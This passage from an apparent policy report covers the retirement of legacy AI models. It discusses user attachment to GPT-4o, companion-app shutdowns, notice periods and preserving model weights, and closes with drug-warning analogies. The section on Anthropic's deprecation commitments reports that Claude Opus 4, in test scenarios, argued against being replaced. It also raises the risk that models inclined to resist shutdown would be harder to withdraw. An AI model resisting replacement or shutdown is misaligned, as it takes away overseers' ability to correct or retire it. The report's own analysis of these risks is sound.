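| Reason | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
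| Help with particular tasks, and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Relationships were the most common reason for protesting, but only 37% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned them. Practical and personal reasons often overlapped. Among protesters who cited help with tasks or a shared working history, 63% also cited trust or a relationship.

About 48% of the posts made a specific demand, and many made more than one.

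| Demand | Share of the 27,560 posts that made one |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop altering how the model behaves | 20.8% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatising people who use AI this way | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12.2% |
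| Make transitions fairer | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 3.5% |
| Other | 1.4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

Users asked for accountability in more posts than they asked for GPT-4o itself. OpenAI could have met some of the demands for accountability, such as better explanations, without keeping the model.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder. For the six main reasons, the coder's agreement with a majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is high enough to trust the broad pattern, but not to rank reasons whose percentages differ by only a point or two.

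Reactions also seem to have differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from the first 48 hours. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which more often protested or joked. Naito attributes the difference to Japanese culture, which he says encourages people to define themselves through relationships. But the sample is small and mostly from X, where the people who post about AI may differ between the two languages.

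### What protest posts can't show

None of these percentages describes GPT-4o's users as a whole. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Lai's came from 381 accounts, ten of which wrote 28% of the posts. People who switched to GPT-5 without minding had no reason to use the hashtag. People too isolated or embarrassed to grieve in public may not have used it either, so the posts could overstate or understate how much attached users suffered.

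The figures also depend on what researchers count as attachment. Naito found attachment in 38% of English posts, while Lai found it in 27% over an overlapping period, even though Lai collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag.

The posts show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o and that many protesters also had other objections. People who had settled on other services had little reason to keep posting about GPT-4o, so the rarity of posts about alternatives doesn't mean that few people left.

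### When companion apps changed or closed

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. The companions still replied, but users described them as "cold" or "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts from before and after the change with reactions to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 by GPT-5. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and used more language associated with poor mental health. The same researchers asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, including other technologies. Users expected to mourn only a pet more than their AI companion.

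Another app, Soulmate, shut down completely some months later, after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks (2024) gathered written responses from 58 of its users around that time. Most experienced the shutdown as both an emotional and a technical event, and many described it as a death, figuratively or literally. Many also tried to recreate their companion on another service. Lai explains that recreating a companion made sense to people who thought of it as a personality they could move, but not to people who thought it existed only in that app. Lai places most Keep4o protesters in the second group. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote about a companion.

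These studies show how people describe a loss, but not whether their wellbeing declines. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Disrupted Companionship*. They identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended an AI companion, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of these, they had enough Reddit data to compare the 90 days before the change with the two weeks after it. They used software to look for signs of distress in about 7 million posts and comments. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

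Immediately after a typical disruption, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it showed signs of stress rose by about 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, but this estimate is less certain, and the plausible range runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when a company removed something that people's relationships with their companions depended on than when it only made the service less convenient.

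Practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version, seems to have limited the rise in lonely language. Relative to where they started, the odds of such language ended up about 49% higher where the company offered no such help than where it did (plausible range 7% to 108%). The gap then shrank by nearly 4% a day, fast enough to close in a little over ten days.

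Because Do and colleagues measured posts rather than people, the share of distressed posts could rise without any change in users' health if distressed users post more after a shutdown and contented ones drift away. Software that looks for particular words may also mistake a sentence about a companion "dying" for a sign of something worse. The researchers usually included a change only if users had complained about it, so their sample tends to leave out changes that people accepted calmly. The results give a developer good reason to expect some short-term distress, but they don't show how many people will be harmed or how badly.

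### Whether attachment counts in the model's favour

The case for giving weight to users' attachment doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o cared about them. People can be hurt by losing anything that had an important place in their lives, including a house or a job. The loss may also fall on people with little else to turn to. Do and colleagues cite research in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite findings that the most attached users often have low self-esteem and high social anxiety. One petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argues that the model served as assistive technology for neurodivergent people, such as those who are autistic.

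Luo and Chen Ying Claude (2026) go further and call the discontinuation of a model a form of "dispossession". According to Wu, they argue that it can disrupt people's relationships and established ways of using AI, and that existing law and ethics don't adequately address these losses. The word goes too far if it implies that subscribers owned GPT-4o, since they had paid for access to a service. It fits better for what users made themselves, such as years of conversation and working methods built around one model's behavior. This is a stronger reason to help people keep their work than to keep the model running forever.

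Critics such as Terre, whose argument VentureBeat reported, answer that people became attached to GPT-4o because it flattered them. If attachment were a reason to keep a model, a developer could protect a harmful one by making it harder to give up. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, Wu reports. That month, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI).

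Naito also worries that once many people are attached to a model, changing it for safety reasons becomes commercially and politically difficult, so a developer has only a limited time to fix problems easily.

The best reply to the critics is that flattery doesn't explain most of what the protesters wrote. Many objected to the lack of choice or said GPT-5 did their work badly. People may also have valued GPT-4o for good qualities, such as patience. In Keeman and Keeman's scripted tests, GPT-4o was no more empathetic than two other OpenAI models but was worse at spotting crises. This suggests that a model can be as warm as GPT-4o without being as dangerous.

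Critics can respond that some of these reasons are less practical than they look. Few of Lai's posts mentioned productivity, and a user who finds no equivalent replacement may be missing the flattery without recognising it. Users' own accounts aren't enough to settle this. One protester credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and may well be right, but someone who had stopped socialising with anyone except a chatbot might write the same thing.

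Much of this dispute comes from confusing whether a model is good for someone with whether losing it suddenly will hurt them. Attachment is strong evidence that the sudden loss will hurt, but weak evidence that the model is good for them. Doctors don't count dependence on a drug as a benefit, but they often reduce the dose gradually because stopping at once can do harm. Similarly, attachment can justify a slower and more careful withdrawal, but not, by itself, keeping an unsafe model indefinitely.

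A stronger case for keeping access would need evidence that the older model helps an identifiable group in a way its successor doesn't, as warfarin helps people with mechanical heart valves. Neurodivergent users could be such a group. Researchers could test this by comparing how well the same people communicate or manage daily tasks with each model.

They could also investigate the larger dispute by following attached users for several months after a withdrawal. Most people should end up better off without the model if their attachment was mainly a symptom of its faults, but many would still be worse off after the first shock had passed if they had lost something valuable. Do and colleagues' data cover only two weeks, which is too short a period to tell which explanation is right.

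### How to end access with less harm

A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons should still plan the withdrawal carefully. Half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues identified happened at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. In 20 of the 30 cases the company gave users no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues called Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chats "much-needed", but some users described the experience as "absolute hell".

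Do and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, though depressive language may have increased gradually afterwards. Announcing a withdrawal is therefore probably not enough on its own.

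The retirement date should also be firm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied around 800 Reddit posts about the end of AI relationships and found that people who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new model, watched the companion fail again, and described this as an addiction. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 relieved many users but also gave them reason to think the next removal could be reversed. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026.

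One of the protesters in Lai's study wished for a chance to say goodbye. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the GPT-5 launch demonstration, but this is unlikely to have felt like much of a goodbye to users who were about to lose the model. Naito recommends a short period in which users have both models, so they can get used to the change. The developer could also let each user choose when to stop before the final date, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more closure when users ended the relationship themselves.

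A farewell period is risky if the model flatters people. It might agree with a desperate user that the shutdown is murder, or that life won't be worth living afterwards. The developer should test how the model handles these conversations before announcing the shutdown date. If the developer can't make them safe, it should keep the farewell period very short or route such conversations to the successor.

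Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, gave users tools to export their conversations when it turned towards business products. OpenAI kept old GPT-4o chats readable in ChatGPT, but a downloadable copy protects what users wrote regardless of what the company does later. Some people will use it to recreate their companion on a less safe service, or to keep trying to revive it. Still, refusing to hand over the text would hurt everyone else and wouldn't stop determined users, who could copy it by hand.

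A developer can find the people most likely to struggle without reading private conversations. Naito suggests looking at daily use over a long period, repeated returns to the old model after the withdrawal notice, and voluntary surveys. The developer could contact these users early, explain what will change and direct them to human support. The message shouldn't assume that anything is wrong with them, because heavy use isn't proof of distress. If distress rises as soon as access ends, as Do and colleagues' figures suggest, help needs to be ready that day.

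Giving users several weeks to say goodbye makes sense when a model is somewhat less safe than its successor. If the developer believes the model is encouraging suicides, withdrawal can't wait that long, so most of the support for users has to come after access ends.

### The demand to publish GPT-4o's weights

By October 2026 some campaigners had stopped asking OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o and were asking for its weights instead. On 7 October a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it no longer develops, starting with GPT-4o. BlueBeba didn't ask for the training data, the training process or any internal tools, and compared the request to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. BlueBeba also accused OpenAI of treating the model as too outdated to offer but too valuable to release.

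Earlier versions of the demand dated from February. A petition for a non-commercial research release had 472 signatures by 11 October, according to 量子位, while an older petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930. Damore (2026) announced in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* that a separate petition for open weights, for neurodivergent users, had passed 1,234 signatures the day after the model left ChatGPT. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign by October.

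The coalition based its safety argument on OpenAI's August 2024 assessment, which rated GPT-4o's risks as low in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But the coalition wants a version of GPT-4o from seven months after that assessment. The three ratings also don't cover whether a model encourages delusions or emotional dependence, the risks that most worry GPT-4o's critics.

Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that OpenAI's Dean Ball called open weights a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball was writing in July 2026 about Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, and added that the extra risk from a model like it might be acceptable. GPT-4o is much older and weaker, so publishing its weights would probably give hackers little that they don't already have.

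The risk to vulnerable users is a better objection to publishing the model. The users most eager to get it back might be the ones it had harmed. OpenAI couldn't withdraw it if new evidence of harm appeared, just as it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, and companion apps could train it to flatter people even more.

Publishing the weights might not give attached users much security either. The *Open Source GPT-4o* petition estimates that the weights contain 200 to 500 billion numbers. A model of that size needs far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so most people would have to rely on another company to run it. That company could also change the model or shut it down, though users could then look for a different host.

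The July coalition also made a smaller request, that OpenAI promise not to delete the weights while it decides whether to publish them. Storing the weights privately exposes no users to the model, so the objections to publication don't apply. Private storage would do little for someone grieving now, but it would allow a later release if research showed that GPT-4o had helped some people in ways its successors couldn't.

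## Switching costs, notice and the preservation of retired models

When a developer ends access to an older model, a business that built software on it mostly loses the work it put into adapting to that model. Its staff have written instructions that suit the model, checked its answers and perhaps trained their own version of it. They have to redo much of this for the successor, usually by a date the developer chose.

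### What a business has to redo

Anyone replacing a retiring model first has to find where it is still in use. Digital Matters points out that many website plugins store the model choice in a database, so searching only the code can miss it. A shop that added a chatbot in 2024 may be running GPT-4o mini without anyone there remembering. OpenAI will shut that model off on 14 January 2027, along with the last GPT-4o snapshots, so the final weeks to find it include Christmas and New Year.

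Switching to a successor may take more than changing the model's name in the software. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token than the models it replaces, but by default it reasons before it answers. Digital Matters warns that this can raise the total cost, slow the replies and break function calling, which lets a model trigger actions in other software. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers can no longer adjust the "temperature" of the company's newer models, a number that controls how much the replies vary. A company that kept the temperature low to get consistent answers has to find another way to get them.

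Then the company has to test the results. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. This is fairly easy for a company that sorts invoices, because it knows the right answers and can automate the comparison. A company that uses a model to write to bereaved customers needs people to read the letters. OpenAI also scheduled its testing tool, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before the original GPT-5 was due to leave the API, so customers who kept their tests there had to move those as well.

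Companies in regulated fields may also need a regulator's permission to switch models. US medical device makers, as in Guidant's case, need FDA approval before making a change that affects safety. If a company validated a diagnostic tool with one snapshot of a model, replacing that snapshot could count as such a change, and repeating the validation could easily take longer than the notice period.

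Some customers can pay to delay switching. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers other companies' models, sells "extended access" to some older ones. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million tokens sent and $30 per million returned, double the model's launch price. A customer that sends 100 million tokens a month and gets 20 million back would pay $1,200 a month instead of $600. A year's delay would cost an extra $7,200, which may be less than a few weeks of a programmer's time.

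A company can therefore have good reason to keep using an old model long after a better one exists. But its calculation leaves out any harm the old model does to the people who talk to it, because the company doesn't bear most of that harm.

### The October 2026 shut-off and fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to one customer's examples, such as its past replies to complaints. The customer's version depends on the developer's base model, and when OpenAI retires a base model, it also retires the versions fine-tuned from it.

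In its largest shut-off of 2026, OpenAI set 23 October as the last day for seventeen model versions in the API, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Six of the seventeen entries were for fine-tuned models, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). Each of those six covers every customer's fine-tuned version of a base model, so the number of separate models lost was probably far larger.

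OpenAI had announced the date six months earlier, as its policy requires. But its deprecations page still included a sentence from 2023, written about an earlier round of retirements, saying that fine-tuned models were not affected. Digital Matters thought this was the part of the page most likely to mislead a customer looking for reassurance.

OpenAI was also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and cut off inactive ones in July, and existing customers can start new training jobs only before 6 January 2027. On 7 October Digital Matters wrote that customers had about ten weeks after the shut-off to retrain on a base model OpenAI still supported. A week later OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Digital Matters then reported that customers had no OpenAI base model left to retrain on.

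A customer whose model has been retired can try to get the same results from another model with written instructions, or can fine-tune an open-weight model. The open-weight model is attractive to a business that has just lost a model because the developer cannot later withdraw it, even for safety reasons.

Developers on OpenAI's developer forum have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it has "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement", and have warned that losing an image model may spoil the look of a game. Their posts show what some developers fear, but not how often migrations go wrong.

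### What researchers lose

Scientists normally check a result by repeating the experiment, which they can't do once a hosted model is no longer available. Wu, for example, used GPT-4o mini to sort the Keep4o posts by theme. After 14 January 2027, other researchers can still compare Wu's labels with the posts, but they can't rerun the sorting through the ordinary API. Keeman and Keeman did not give a snapshot date for the GPT-4o they tested. Once all the snapshots are gone, nobody outside OpenAI can identify the one they used by repeating the conversations.

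Using a dated snapshot was the responsible choice for researchers in 2024, as Digital Matters says, but those who chose the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o still lost access to it in the October shut-off.

Saved outputs are a partial substitute for access to a retired model. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for other people's archived outputs from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Researchers can use an archive to recheck an analysis, but they can't ask the old model questions that nobody thought of while it was available.

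Researchers also need old models to judge whether withdrawal was right. Suppose they learn in 2028 how to tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. They would want to apply the method to both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A developer could give a small number of vetted researchers access to both models without exposing the public to the older one.

### Why developers don't keep every model running

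Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to answer requests, so even a model with few users ties up expensive machines. If *F* is the minimum cost of keeping one model ready, keeping *N* models ready costs at least *NF*, even if nobody uses them. Because *F* is the same whether a model has five thousand users or five million, the less popular model has a higher fixed cost per user.

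In September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, saying this would leave enough capacity for both old and new software.

Each model also needs maintenance. When someone discovers a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, the developer has to test every model it still offers and perhaps adjust the filters on each. Its staff will spend most of their time on the models with the most users. A legacy model can therefore become less safe even if it doesn't change, because attackers keep learning while the developer gives it less attention.

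A higher price, such as Bedrock charges for extended access, can solve the capacity problem, but it leaves the safety problem unsolved and could make it worse by giving the developer a reason to keep selling the model.

### Notice periods in December 2026

The main published policies differ a good deal in how long customers have to move.

| Provider | Notice before access ends | Closed to new customers first? | Shorter notice for safety? |
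|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google Cloud | No minimum stated | Yes, for the last month | Not stated |
| AWS Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Yes, from the start of the notice period | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol |

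The Google Cloud terms come from its lifecycle page as of May 2026. The Bedrock terms come from AWS's *Model lifecycle* and apply to models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026.

Developers can become less generous with notice over time. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. But it does tell customers the earliest date it might retire each current model, generally a year after release, which helps them plan.

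Google has moved faster through its Gemini API, the service it offers directly to software developers. In September 2026 it said that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. On 2 November it announced that it would redirect requests for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to newer models from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google gave 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released for general use on 13 October, so customers will have had that model for nine weeks.

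At this pace, a business can easily be unprepared for a model's retirement. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, Marián described returning to a project after a break, ready to deploy software built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. HeDiscovered that the model had two months left. A forum reply said that this was normal and that Google always offers a replacement of the same kind. A replacement helps, but the software would still need retesting before it reached its first customer.

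OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS let requests to a retired model fail, while Google's Gemini API often passes them to a newer model and charges that model's price. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because a business notices an error immediately but may not notice that a different model is answering its customers.

Firerun's argument is convincing for routine retirements. In an urgent safety withdrawal, though, rerouting lets people keep getting replies from a model that the developer believes is safer. Someone in a crisis may be better off with an unfamiliar answer than with an error message. The developer should still tell the business immediately, so that it can check what its customers are now seeing.

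### Which policies allow for a safety withdrawal

Only OpenAI's policy clearly separates safety withdrawals from routine retirements, by making an exception for safety or compliance concerns. The policy doesn't define these concerns or commit OpenAI to telling customers when it uses the exception, so customers who get short notice can't tell whether OpenAI is using it or missing its notice target. In August 2026 OpenAI promised on its deprecations page to give as much notice as reasonably possible when the exception applied, but the sentence was missing from the page by November.

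Anthropic's page has no such exception, and Mythos 5 shows why it might need one. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed Mythos 5 as active, with retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027, even though Mythos 5.2, which did far better in Anthropic's sandbox test, had been out for almost a month. Anthropic calls its retirement dates tentative and may have other rights in its contracts, so it could probably act sooner. But a customer reading the page would reasonably plan on having Mythos 5 until June.

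Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to platforms it operates. Bedrock, which hosts models for other companies, sets its own. If Anthropic withdrew a model for safety reasons and Bedrock followed its usual timetable, customers could keep using the model there for months. OpenAI has addressed this for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's retirement terms on Bedrock, including the safety exception. Any developer that sells through a host should want the same clause.

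### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to writing a report whenever it deprecates a model. Each report will include an interview in which staff ask the model about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences or to publish the reports.

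Anthropic gave four reasons for taking these steps. Two are that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. The third is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when it had no ethical options left, it sometimes behaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning. Anthropic trains its models to respond better in these situations, and it also hopes that making retirement less drastic will give them less reason to resist it.

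Anthropic's fourth reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences that retirement could affect. If there is some chance of this, keeping the weights is a cheap precaution, because the model could then be run again.

Anthropic tried the interview process on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement, but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for people moving between models. Both steps would have been sensible even if nobody thought the model's preferences mattered.

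### How Anthropic handled Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic announced its retirement in June 2025 and formally retired it on 5 January 2026. This retirement is closer to a restriction, since all paying users of the Claude app can still use the model and other companies can request API access. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

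Anthropic said it started with Opus 3 because researchers found the model interesting and many users loved it. The company described Opus 3 as its most aligned model at release, meaning the one that behaved most as Anthropic intended, and praised its honesty and emotional sensitivity.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 produced answers saying that it was at peace with retirement but would like to share its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog and said it would post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. It said it would review the essays before posting but not edit them, and would rarely veto one. It also said that the essays do not speak for the company, and it did not promise to treat other models the same way.

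One objection is that interviewing models and publishing their essays after retirement goes too far. A model's interview answers depend on its training and on how the questions are phrased, and Anthropic admits that context can bias them. Publishing a retired model's essays may encourage people to believe that retirement hurts it, which could make the next withdrawal more painful for attached users. It could also make the developer less willing to withdraw models. If a model's objections to being shut off counted in favour of keeping it, the models most inclined to resist would be the hardest to withdraw, and those may be the ones a developer most needs to retire.

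Others could fairly say Anthropic does too little. Its promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company does. Stored weights don't help a researcher who wants to test the model now. And if model welfare is a serious reason for these measures, popularity is a strange way to choose which model gets a blog, because an unpopular model's experiences would matter just as much.

Storing a retired model's weights costs little, though the developer has to guard against theft. Developers should keep the weights even of a model they have withdrawn as dangerous, since investigators may need to examine it. Continued public access was defensible for Opus 3, which Anthropic was not retiring over any safety fault, but it would defeat the purpose of withdrawing a model for safety reasons.

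### Risks that remain after shut-off

A withdrawn model can still cause harm through the records and habits it leaves behind. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sorts what remains into six kinds: lost public trust, unclear responsibility, lost human skill, contaminated data, procedures that still assume the system exists, and harm to people that nobody has put right.

Frimpong's best evidence is the case of the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm between 2013 and 2019 to flag claims for childcare benefit as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Switching the algorithm off didn't cancel those debts, and government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

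That system made decisions about named people, so its effects are easier to trace than a chatbot's. But businesses use general models for similar work. If an insurer used a faulty model to label customers as suspicious, the labels will stay in the insurer's files after the developer withdraws the model, and the successor may use them as facts. The developer usually can't see those files, but it can tell businesses that used the model what the fault was and which dates it covers, so they know which records to recheck.

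Frimpong proposes a detailed protocol for shutting systems down, in which an organisation preserves records of what the system did, reviews incidents, gives people a way to challenge past decisions and assigns someone responsibility for the remaining problems. Frimpong recognises that few companies would adopt it voluntarily, because they would be producing the evidence most useful to anyone suing them, and therefore suggests that regulators or large customers require it, with some legal protection for companies that report their failures honestly.

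### A procedure for planned withdrawal

The developer should first record why it is withdrawing the model, because the reason determines how quickly it has to act. A planned withdrawal then has seven steps.

1. **Close the model to new users.** AWS does this as soon as the notice period starts, and may also cut off existing customers who haven't used the model for 15 days. The developer has to decide who counts as new. A companion app may be an existing API customer and still sign up thousands of new people every week, so a safety withdrawal should also stop the app from adding users to the old model.

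2. **Announce the date and the reason.** The choice is how much to reveal. The developer should name the weakness but not the way to exploit it. Someone using another company's chatbot won't see the developer's email, so the developer should require that company to pass on the warning.

3. **Offer a tested replacement.** Customers need both models for a time so that they can compare them, along with an honest list of what the successor does worse. The developer must also choose a replacement that will last. OpenAI changed its recommended replacement for the original GPT-5 during the notice period, so customers who moved promptly may have to repeat the work sooner. A guaranteed year on the replacement would avoid penalising them.

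4. **Allow exceptions.** These should depend on what the customer uses the model for, not on how much it pays, and each should have an end date. The developer should also keep a correct public list. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT and then, a few lines later, lists it among the available models.

5. **Shut the model off.** The developer can let requests fail or send them to the successor. In a routine retirement, failure is usually better, and a planned outage of an hour or so a few weeks earlier will reveal software that everyone had forgotten. The shutdown has to include fine-tuned versions, cloud hosts and any capacity reserved for particular customers.

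6. **Preserve the model.** The weights are of little use without the software that ran them, so the developer should keep both, with the test results and the filters in use at the time. It then has to choose who may run the model, and for what purpose.

7. **Review what happened.** The developer should find out where users went, whether they came to harm and whether customers have corrected their records. One named person should be responsible for this, since the team that ran the model will probably have moved on to another.

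The right length of notice depends on how much harm each extra month allows. Suppose an older model causes 10 serious harms a year per million users and its successor causes 4. Another month of access to the older model then adds about half a serious harm per million users. If the older model causes 1,000 a year, another month adds about 83. Later months of notice also help businesses less than earlier ones. In the first month, a business can find its old code and start testing, while a sixth month mostly helps businesses that haven't yet acted on the notice.

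The periods below are judgements rather than results of a calculation, but they show how the steps could shorten.

| Situation | New users | Existing users | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor is no safer | Closed at the announcement | 6 months | For a fixed period, at a higher price if necessary |
| The successor is clearly safer, but serious harm from the older model is rare | Closed the same day | 2 to 3 months for business software, several weeks for personal conversations | Only for uses that the risk doesn't affect |
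| The older model is probably causing serious harm | Closed immediately | A few days | Only where a sudden stop would itself be dangerous, with added safeguards |
| Severe harm is under way and the developer can't contain it | Closed immediately | Hours | None |

In the two most urgent cases, the developer can't follow the steps in order. It has to shut the model off completely, or almost completely, while still writing the announcement, and the replacement may have to be an older version, as it was when OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The developer supports attached users and helps with broken software afterwards. It can prepare by keeping a tested fallback ready for every model it offers and telling business customers in advance which model will replace theirs if it has to be withdrawn overnight.

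## Warnings and added safeguards instead of withdrawal

Instead of withdrawing a legacy model, a developer can try to make it safer by warning its users or adding safeguards. The FDA tried warnings first with several drugs that later left the market, and researchers who checked whether doctors and pharmacists had followed the warnings found mostly discouraging results.

### What doctors and pharmacists did after a warning

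The 1992 warning about terfenadine, a hay-fever drug that the FDA later withdrew, had one of the better results. Erythromycin and ketoconazole make terfenadine dangerous, and pharmacy claims from 1988 to 1994 show how often patients filled a prescription for either drug within two days of one for terfenadine. The rate dropped quickly as news of the danger spread in 1992, both in a large health plan and in the Michigan and Ohio programmes of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

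When Cavuto and colleagues tried to fill prescriptions for terfenadine and erythromycin together at 50 pharmacies in the Washington, D.C., area, 16 still filled both. When asked directly, nine of those 16 pharmacists said there was no problem with taking the two drugs together. Yet 48 of the 50 pharmacies had software meant to catch such combinations, according to Sandson's *Drug-Drug Interactions*.

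Either the software raised no alert or the pharmacists ignored it, and both failures are common. Sandson cites a test of nine such programs in which the weakest caught 44% of well-established interactions and the best caught 88%. In another study, pharmacy students observed pharmacists overriding all 51 interaction alerts their computers produced. Alerts can still do a lot of good. In an Israeli study of 775,186 patients, exposure to potentially severe interactions fell by 62.8% after clinics introduced a computerised alert system.

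Cisapride, a drug for severe night-time heartburn, could cause fatal heart rhythms in some patients. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the drug's boxed warning to say who should not take it, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals. Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, used records from two health plans and a state Medicaid programme to compare 24,840 users in the year before the change with 22,459 in the year after. The share who should not have been taking cisapride, because of another medicine or an illness, fell from 26% to 24% in one health plan, from 30% to 28% in the other, and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. There was little improvement even among patients who started the drug after the warning.

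*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000) reports more favourable results. Dangerous overlaps between cisapride and other medicines fell by 15% after a warning in October 1995 and by a further 30% after another in June 1998. But these are relative falls from a low rate. *Coprescribing and Codispensing of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* examined 131,485 cisapride prescriptions dispensed after the warnings began and found that 3.4% overlapped with a drug that the label ruled out. If the rate was about 4% before June 1998, a 30% fall would remove roughly one dangerous overlap per hundred cisapride prescriptions, which is not far from the change of two users per hundred that Smalley and colleagues found.

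Simple before-and-after comparisons like Smalley's also tend to overstate a warning's effect because they do not account for trends already under way, as *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out. A result close to zero is therefore good evidence that the warning had little effect, unless dangerous prescribing had been rising and the warning stopped the rise.

Graham and colleagues compared liver testing among patients taking troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver, across four periods between April 1997 and September 1999. In the first period, the label required no liver tests. In the next three, it required six, then eight, then twelve blood tests in a patient's first year. The share of patients tested before starting the drug rose from 15% to 44.6%. In the last period, however, only 33.4% had a follow-up test after a month, and 13% after five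 months of continuous use. Fewer than 5% had every test the label required. These figures come from *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001) in Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter that had advised readers to avoid the drug since January 1998.

### When a warning works
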